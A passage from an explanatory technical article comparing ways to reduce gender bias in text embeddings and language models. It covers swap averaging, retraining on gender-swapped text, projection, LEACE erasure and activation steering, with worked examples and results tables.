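The theorem doesn't show that swap averaging is optimal, because it concerns an average of predictions weighted by group size, while swap averaging takes an equally weighted average of embeddings. The two agree if the groups are equally large and the predictor only computes a weighted sum, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a classifier computes a score of 4 for one version of a sentence and 0 for the other, then converts each score $z$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.74. If the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, the averaged embedding gets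 a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Both methods give the two versions the same prediction, but if 0.98 and 0.50 were the best predictions for the separate versions, 0.74 is the better compromise for equal groups.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method, averaging predictions, with Zuo and colleagues' averaging of features on synthetic data, where the true counterfactuals were known. Both methods were perfectly fair, but averaging predictions had lower error. With unlimited data, the two should do equally well, because Zuo and colleagues' method also gives the predictor the hidden factors. The difference probably arose because the predictor learned from a limited sample. Neither experiment used text.

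The researchers also calculated the effect of small errors in the counterfactual. Suppose the estimated features are never further than $\varepsilon$ from the correct ones, and the prediction never changes by more than $L$ times the distance the features move. The average difference between a person's prediction and their counterfactual prediction is then at most $L\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 if, for example, $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. In the disease example with equal groups, the resulting squared error could exceed that of the best fair predictor by up to 0.0125, which is more than the 0.01 that fairness itself adds.

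The same bound holds for averaged embeddings if $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the embeddings of the faulty copy and the correct one. The difference between the two averages combines two such errors, each halved, so it is at most $\varepsilon$.

For a text classifier, $L$ may be very large. Janiak and colleagues found places where a tiny change in the vector greatly changes a network's output. In such places, even one missed word could change the classifier's decision.

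## How does averaging compare with retraining and with erasing a gender direction?

Retraining on swapped text and erasing a gender direction can both weaken stereotypes that swap averaging leaves in place, but neither guarantees that a text and its gender-swapped copy will have the same embedding. Retraining also requires access to the model's weights and far more computation than averaging. Erasure takes less computation than averaging because it needs only one pass through the model, but it removes only the gender information that lies along the directions a developer has found.

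### What retraining can change

A language model learns its stereotypes largely from which words occur together, and swap augmentation changes those statistics. ELMo's training corpus, for example, had 81,000 male and 36,000 female pronouns near stereotypically female occupations. Adding a swapped copy of every text would make it 117,000 of each. In general, if an occupation appears with $n_f$ female and $n_m$ male pronouns, the female share after augmentation is

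$$\frac{n_f + n_m}{2(n_f + n_m)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the original counts were.

An encoder trained on that corpus could not learn from pronouns that nurses are usually women. Retraining can therefore change the shared part $c(x)$, which averaging keeps. In the earlier invented example, retraining could bring the occupational coordinates of "nurse" and "engineer" closer to zero.

This benefit requires retraining the encoder. In the 2019 experiment, where augmentation nearly closed the stereotype gap, the researchers retrained only the coreference system. ELMo's vectors still contained the stereotypes, but the retrained system presumably relied on them less.

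### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, altered part of a model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from ordinary text. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. The experiment had four steps:

1. Test a checkpoint on WinoBias and keep the sentence pairs where it got the pro-stereotype version right and the anti-stereotype version wrong.
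2. Find documents that mention the occupations in those pairs, within the batch of training text just before that checkpoint.
3. Change every pronoun in those documents that fits the stereotype to the other gender.
4. Return to the previous checkpoint, repeat the training on the altered batch, and compare the result with a repeat on the original batch.

The repeated stretch of training lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, and the team ran each condition three times. The changes affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. The stereotype gap shrank in both models, for both male and female occupations. It shrank more in the smaller model, which had started with the larger gap.

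The original checkpoint had a gap of 100 points on these sentences because of how the team chose them. Some of that gap would disappear in any repeat run, since even identical training gave slightly different results each time. The repeats on unaltered text account for this, but each comparison uses only 18 to 91 sentence pairs.

The experiment also differs from ordinary augmentation in that it reversed stereotypical pronouns instead of balancing them. A document about a nurse that had only "she" would have only "he" afterwards. This may have cancelled a stereotype the model had already learned, and later training on ordinary text could bring it back. Nadkarni and colleagues acknowledge that results from such short, early stretches of training may not carry over to a fully trained model.

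### Augmentation with added context

A developer can also train a finished model further on swapped text, but this can make it worse at ordinary language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* attributes the damage to swapped sentences that differ too much from natural text. To address this, it uses Llama 3 8B to reword swapped sentences from news commentary and add context. A filter then drops the 30% of new sentences that are most ambiguous for the smaller model being trained, measured by how much several sampled rewordings differ in meaning.

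The table compares this method with plain augmentation. The stereotype columns show how often the model scored a stereotypical option higher than an anti-stereotypical one in two tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no overall tendency either way. The language column shows how often it scored a meaningful option higher than a meaningless one.

| Model | Training | StereoSet stereotype | CrowS-Pairs stereotype | Language |
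|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Unaltered | 60.0% | 58.0% | 79.9% |
| BERT | Plain augmentation | 58.6% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| BERT | Added context | 57.8% | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-2 | Unaltered | 63.2% | 51.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2 | Plain augmentation | 57.3% | 50.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-2 | Added context | 56.1% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

Adding context prevented most of the damage to the models' language ability. This may be partly because the models trained on fluent text from a larger model, which could help regardless of how it affected the swaps. The reduction in bias on StereoSet was modest. BERT's stereotype score kept about four fifths of its excess over 50%, the unbiased score, and GPT-2's kept just under half.

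Chatbots can also be trained with rewards, as in Demir and colleagues' methods, which don't require rewriting the original training text.

### Erasing a gender direction

The standard way to erase gender from static embeddings dates from 2016, when Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced it. A developer subtracts the vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she", then uses principal component analysis to find the direction $g$ along which these differences vary most. The next step is the one Xiao and Li used for grammatical gender. With $g$ scaled to length one, it turns a vector $v$ into

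$$v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g.$$

The number $v \cdot g$ measures how far $v$ extends along the gender direction. The new vector doesn't extend along it at all:

$$v' \cdot g = v \cdot g - (v \cdot g)(g \cdot g) = 0$$

Erasing a gender direction is a projection that uses the same direction for every text, whereas averaging subtracts $d(x)$, half the difference between the text's own two embeddings. The earlier example, with coordinates for context gender, occupational gender and everything else, shows why this matters.

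| Method | "Nurse" with "she" | "Nurse" with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.5, 1.0) | (−0.4, 0.5, 1.0) |
| Averaging | (0.2, 0.5, 1.0) | (0.2, 0.5, 1.0) |
| Projection with $g = (1, 0, 0)$ | (0, 0.5, 1.0) | (0, 0.5, 1.0) |
| Projection with $g = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | (0.05, −0.06, 1.0) | (−0.38, 0.51, 1.0) |

If $g$ is exactly the direction in which the pronoun moves the vector, projection does slightly better than averaging, because it also removes the leftover 0.2. If $g$ is a little off, the two vectors still differ after projection, and a program could tell which sentence had "she". Projection is guaranteed to give both versions the same vector only if $f(x) - f(s(x))$ is a multiple of $g$ for every text $x$.

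Projection can help with sentences that contain no gendered words, but averaging cannot. For example, averaging leaves the embedding of "The nurse was tired" unchanged because there is no word to swap, while projection can still remove gender that the model associates with "nurse".

### What projection removes in practice

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) found that one direction captures much of the difference between gendered word pairs, but far from all of it. The first principal component accounted for about 48% of the variance, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%.

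In GloVe, word2vec and FastText, removing the first component reduced "direct bias" (the average size of $v \cdot g$ for neutral words) almost to zero. If $g$ was that same component, as seems likely, this drop follows from the algebra. WEAT, a more independent test, compares how close sets of words lie to each other, such as career words to men's names. WEAT scores fell more slowly as the researchers removed more components, and sometimes rose. The vectors also moved further from their original positions and kept fewer of their nearest neighbours.

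Projection can also damage gender information that should survive debiasing. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this with analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". With embeddings trained on news text, the error rate was 9.3% before debiasing and 27.1% after the best version of projection. With embeddings trained on Wikipedia, it rose from 8.7% to 18.8%. Embeddings trained on swapped text did at least as well as the untreated ones.

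Two older methods extended erasure to contextual embeddings. Sent-Debias (Liang and colleagues, 2020) finds the gender direction by putting different gendered words into natural sentences and comparing their embeddings. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) combined erasure with retraining by fine-tuning the encoder so that its vectors for stereotyped words are at right angles to those for gendered words.

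### Averaging with a learned swap

Lauscher and colleagues (2020) developed a method between averaging and erasure. From two lists of words, such as male and female terms, they learn a matrix $W$ that moves the vectors of one list towards those of the other. They then average every word's vector with its transformed version:

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2}(v + Wv)$$

No program has to rewrite any text, and the method also applies to words such as "nurse" that have no counterpart.

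In the simplest case, $W$ acts as a mirror that reverses the gender direction and changes nothing else. Then $Wv = v - 2(v \cdot g)g$, and the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v + v - 2(v \cdot g)\,g\big] = v - (v \cdot g)\,g.$$

This is the projection formula, so projection averages a vector with its mirror image. A learned $W$ may not be a perfect mirror. If applying it twice doesn't restore the original vector, the average for $v$ can differ from the average for $Wv$, which is the same problem as with "his keys".

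Averaging over real text swaps runs the encoder on each swapped copy, so it doesn't assume that a single matrix can change the gender of every text.

### The objection that debiasing only hides bias

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that methods such as projection mostly hide bias. After two kinds of debiasing, the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender. For example, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer".

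According to a blog post about the paper *Lipstick on a Pig*, the researchers sorted the most biased words into two clusters, which matched the words' original gender associations 99.9% of the time before debiasing. After debiasing, the clusters still matched 92.5% of the time with one method and about 85% with the other. A classifier that predicted a word's gender association from its vector was right 98% of the time before debiasing, and 88% and 96% of the time after the two methods, respectively.

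The clustering part of the objection applies fully to swap averaging, which keeps any stereotype that both versions of a sentence share. A classifier could therefore still sort occupations into stereotypically male and female ones.

The claim that removed gender information can be recovered applies only partly to averaging. Projection removes one direction, and a classifier can still find gender in the others. An exact average removes the difference between the original and gender-swapped sentences in every direction, so the original pronoun can't be recovered from it.

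Hall Maudslay and colleagues showed that retraining can partly address the objection. They retrained static embeddings on text in which they had swapped names as well as other gendered words, then tested whether the 1,000 most biased words still formed two gendered clusters. Cluster purity fell by 58% with news text and 39% with Wikipedia. It fell much less when they swapped gendered words but not names.

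By contrast, projection with the same name pairs reduced cluster purity by only 11% and 1%, although on Wikipedia it did better than every other method on tests of direct links between gender and topics such as science.

Even with the retrained embeddings, a classifier still recovered the words' original gender association 88.9% of the time on Wikipedia. But Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue that removing every trace of this association isn't necessarily the right goal. "Engineer" and "car" may both be linked to men, but they would probably be close to each other anyway, because engineers design cars.

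### Erasing more than one direction

Newer methods learn what to erase from labelled examples. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied one of them, LEACE, to document embeddings. Let $X$ be a document's embedding and $C$ its label. LEACE finds the matrix $P$ that moves the embeddings as little as possible while removing all correlation with the label:

$$\min_P\; \mathbb{E}\,\|PX - X\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX, C) = 0$$

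The solution has an exact formula:

$$P = I - W^{+}(W\Sigma_{XC})(W\Sigma_{XC})^{+}W, \qquad W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance of the embeddings, $\Sigma_{XC}$ is their covariance with the label, and $^{+}$ marks a generalised inverse. The matrix $W$ (not Lauscher and colleagues' learned swap) rescales the embeddings so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The middle part picks out the directions that vary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

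After applying $P$, no linear classifier can predict the label better than one that ignores the embedding. This guarantee holds for the data used to compute $P$, and a neural network may still predict the label.

Fan and colleagues erased information about a document's language or source from its embedding, not information about gender. One test involved matching German and Italian summaries of the same Swiss court case. With E5-large, a multilingual model, the right summary came first 17.5% of the time before erasure and 82.6% afterwards. Results on unrelated search and similarity tests did not get worse.

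Erasing a label helped most when that label dominated the embeddings, as a text's language often does. Gender is probably a weaker signal in most documents, so erasing it may change less.

Unlike averaging, LEACE would need a gender label for each document in its training sample. It would then give men's and women's documents the same average embedding. This could remove clues that swapping misses, such as the mention of a women's college. But if most nurses in the sample were women, it would also remove some of the differences between nurses' and engineers' CVs, including ones that an employer needs.

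Erasing gender also requires choosing how many directions to erase. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings of face photographs, each with 512 coordinates. A linear classifier predicted gender from these embeddings with 94.7% accuracy. When they replaced the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender with neutral values, accuracy fell only to 94.0%.

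They then trained a classifier, removed the direction it used, and repeated this. Accuracy was 92.9% after removing one direction, 67.7% after five, and 59.3% after ten. Guessing would give 50%. A few directions therefore held most of the information, but each combined many coordinates.

Erasing one attribute can also affect others. Removing ten directions for gender hardly changed how well a classifier predicted age or race, but removing ten directions for age reduced the accuracy for gender to 55.5%. These results are for images, so the right number of directions for text may be very different. Averaging doesn't require choosing this number because the swapped text determines what to remove.

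### Steering the model's internal values

Activation steering changes a model's internal values while it runs. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried it on TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. They studied race in two datasets, one on urinary infections in young children and one on reoffending (COMPAS).

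The method runs the model on each record twice, once unchanged and once with the person's race changed. The difference between the two runs' internal values at one layer gives a steering vector, which the method scales and adds to that layer whenever the model makes a prediction. The researchers made the changed records in two ways, either altering only the race field or having a language model also update other facts that race might have affected.

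The tests measured how much a prediction changed between a record and its counterfactual. Steering reduced this effect in seven of eight tests, even when the vector came from the other dataset. In the eighth, the effect rose by 16.5 percentage points. Vectors from simple race changes reduced the effect by up to 15.4 points and lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points. Vectors from the language model's records reduced it by 1.8 to 8.8 points and lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points.

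Steering starts from the same difference as averaging but uses it differently. Averaging at that layer would subtract half of each record's own difference, which makes the two versions equal. Steering adds one fixed vector $u$ to both:

$$(a + u) - (a' + u) = a - a'$$

The two versions are still as far apart at that layer as before. Any reduction must come from how later layers respond to the shift, which may explain why the reduction was unreliable. For a simple change of the race field, averaging the two predictions, as Arévalo and Oliva do, would remove the effect completely, but it requires running the model twice for each prediction.

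### Why embedding scores often fail to predict bias in use

A low bias score for an embedding doesn't guarantee fair decisions, because they also depend on how the application uses the vector. Suppose an application multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the products, and the vectors for a man and a woman differ in only one coordinate. If they differ by 1.0 and the weight is 0.1, their totals differ by 0.1. If they differ by 0.1 and the weight is 20, their totals differ by 2. A test based on cosine similarity doesn't take these weights into account.

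The application can also learn stereotypes from its own training data or get gender information from other inputs, as the coreference system probably did from GloVe. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant et al., 2021) found no reliable relationship between bias scores for embeddings and bias scores for applications across tasks and languages.

Two bias tests can give different results for the same model. Unaltered GPT-2 preferred the stereotype 63.2% of the time on StereoSet, which indicates a clear bias, but only 51.5% of the time on CrowS-Pairs, which indicates almost none.

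A model can also get a good stereotype score by losing its ability to tell meaningful text from meaningless text. The augmentation study reports results for BERT with INLP, the repeated erasure that Zhao, Li and colleagues used on photographs. BERT's stereotype score on StereoSet was 49.2%, close to the ideal 50%, but it preferred meaningful options to meaningless ones only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

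*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* also tested BERT and GPT-2 after further training on three practical tasks. Although the version with added context had an advantage over plain augmentation on StereoSet, it was less biased in only one of the six comparisons on these tasks and about equal in the others.

A fair comparison therefore has to test the finished application, using a measure that none of the methods satisfies automatically. Projection always does well on $v \cdot g$, and averaging always passes a swap test if the swap is exact and $m$ is the only input. None of the methods automatically equalises error rates for real men and women, such as how often a classifier fails to recognise male and female surgeons. The comparison should also report accuracy, because a method can reduce bias by destroying useful information.

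Only the 2019 ELMo experiment appears to have compared averaging directly with augmentation, so the table rests mainly on how the methods work.

| Method | What it needs | What it removes | What it can leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap averaging | A reversible swap for each text | All differences between a text and its swapped copy | Stereotypes that both versions share | A second pass for each text with gendered words |
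| Retraining on swapped text | Model weights, training text and swapped copies | Some learned links between gendered words and other words | Links between other words, and differences between the two versions | A training run, and sometimes worse language |
| Projection | A list of gendered word pairs | Gender along one direction | Gender in other directions, including clusters | Damage to factual gender |
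| Linear erasure (LEACE) | A gender label for each document in a sample | Everything a linear classifier could use to predict gender in that sample | Patterns that only a more complex classifier can find | Loss of useful facts that correlate with gender |
| Activation steering | Access to internal layers, and pairs of original and changed inputs | Part of the effect on predictions, without a guarantee | Differences at the steered layer | Tuning, and some loss of accuracy |
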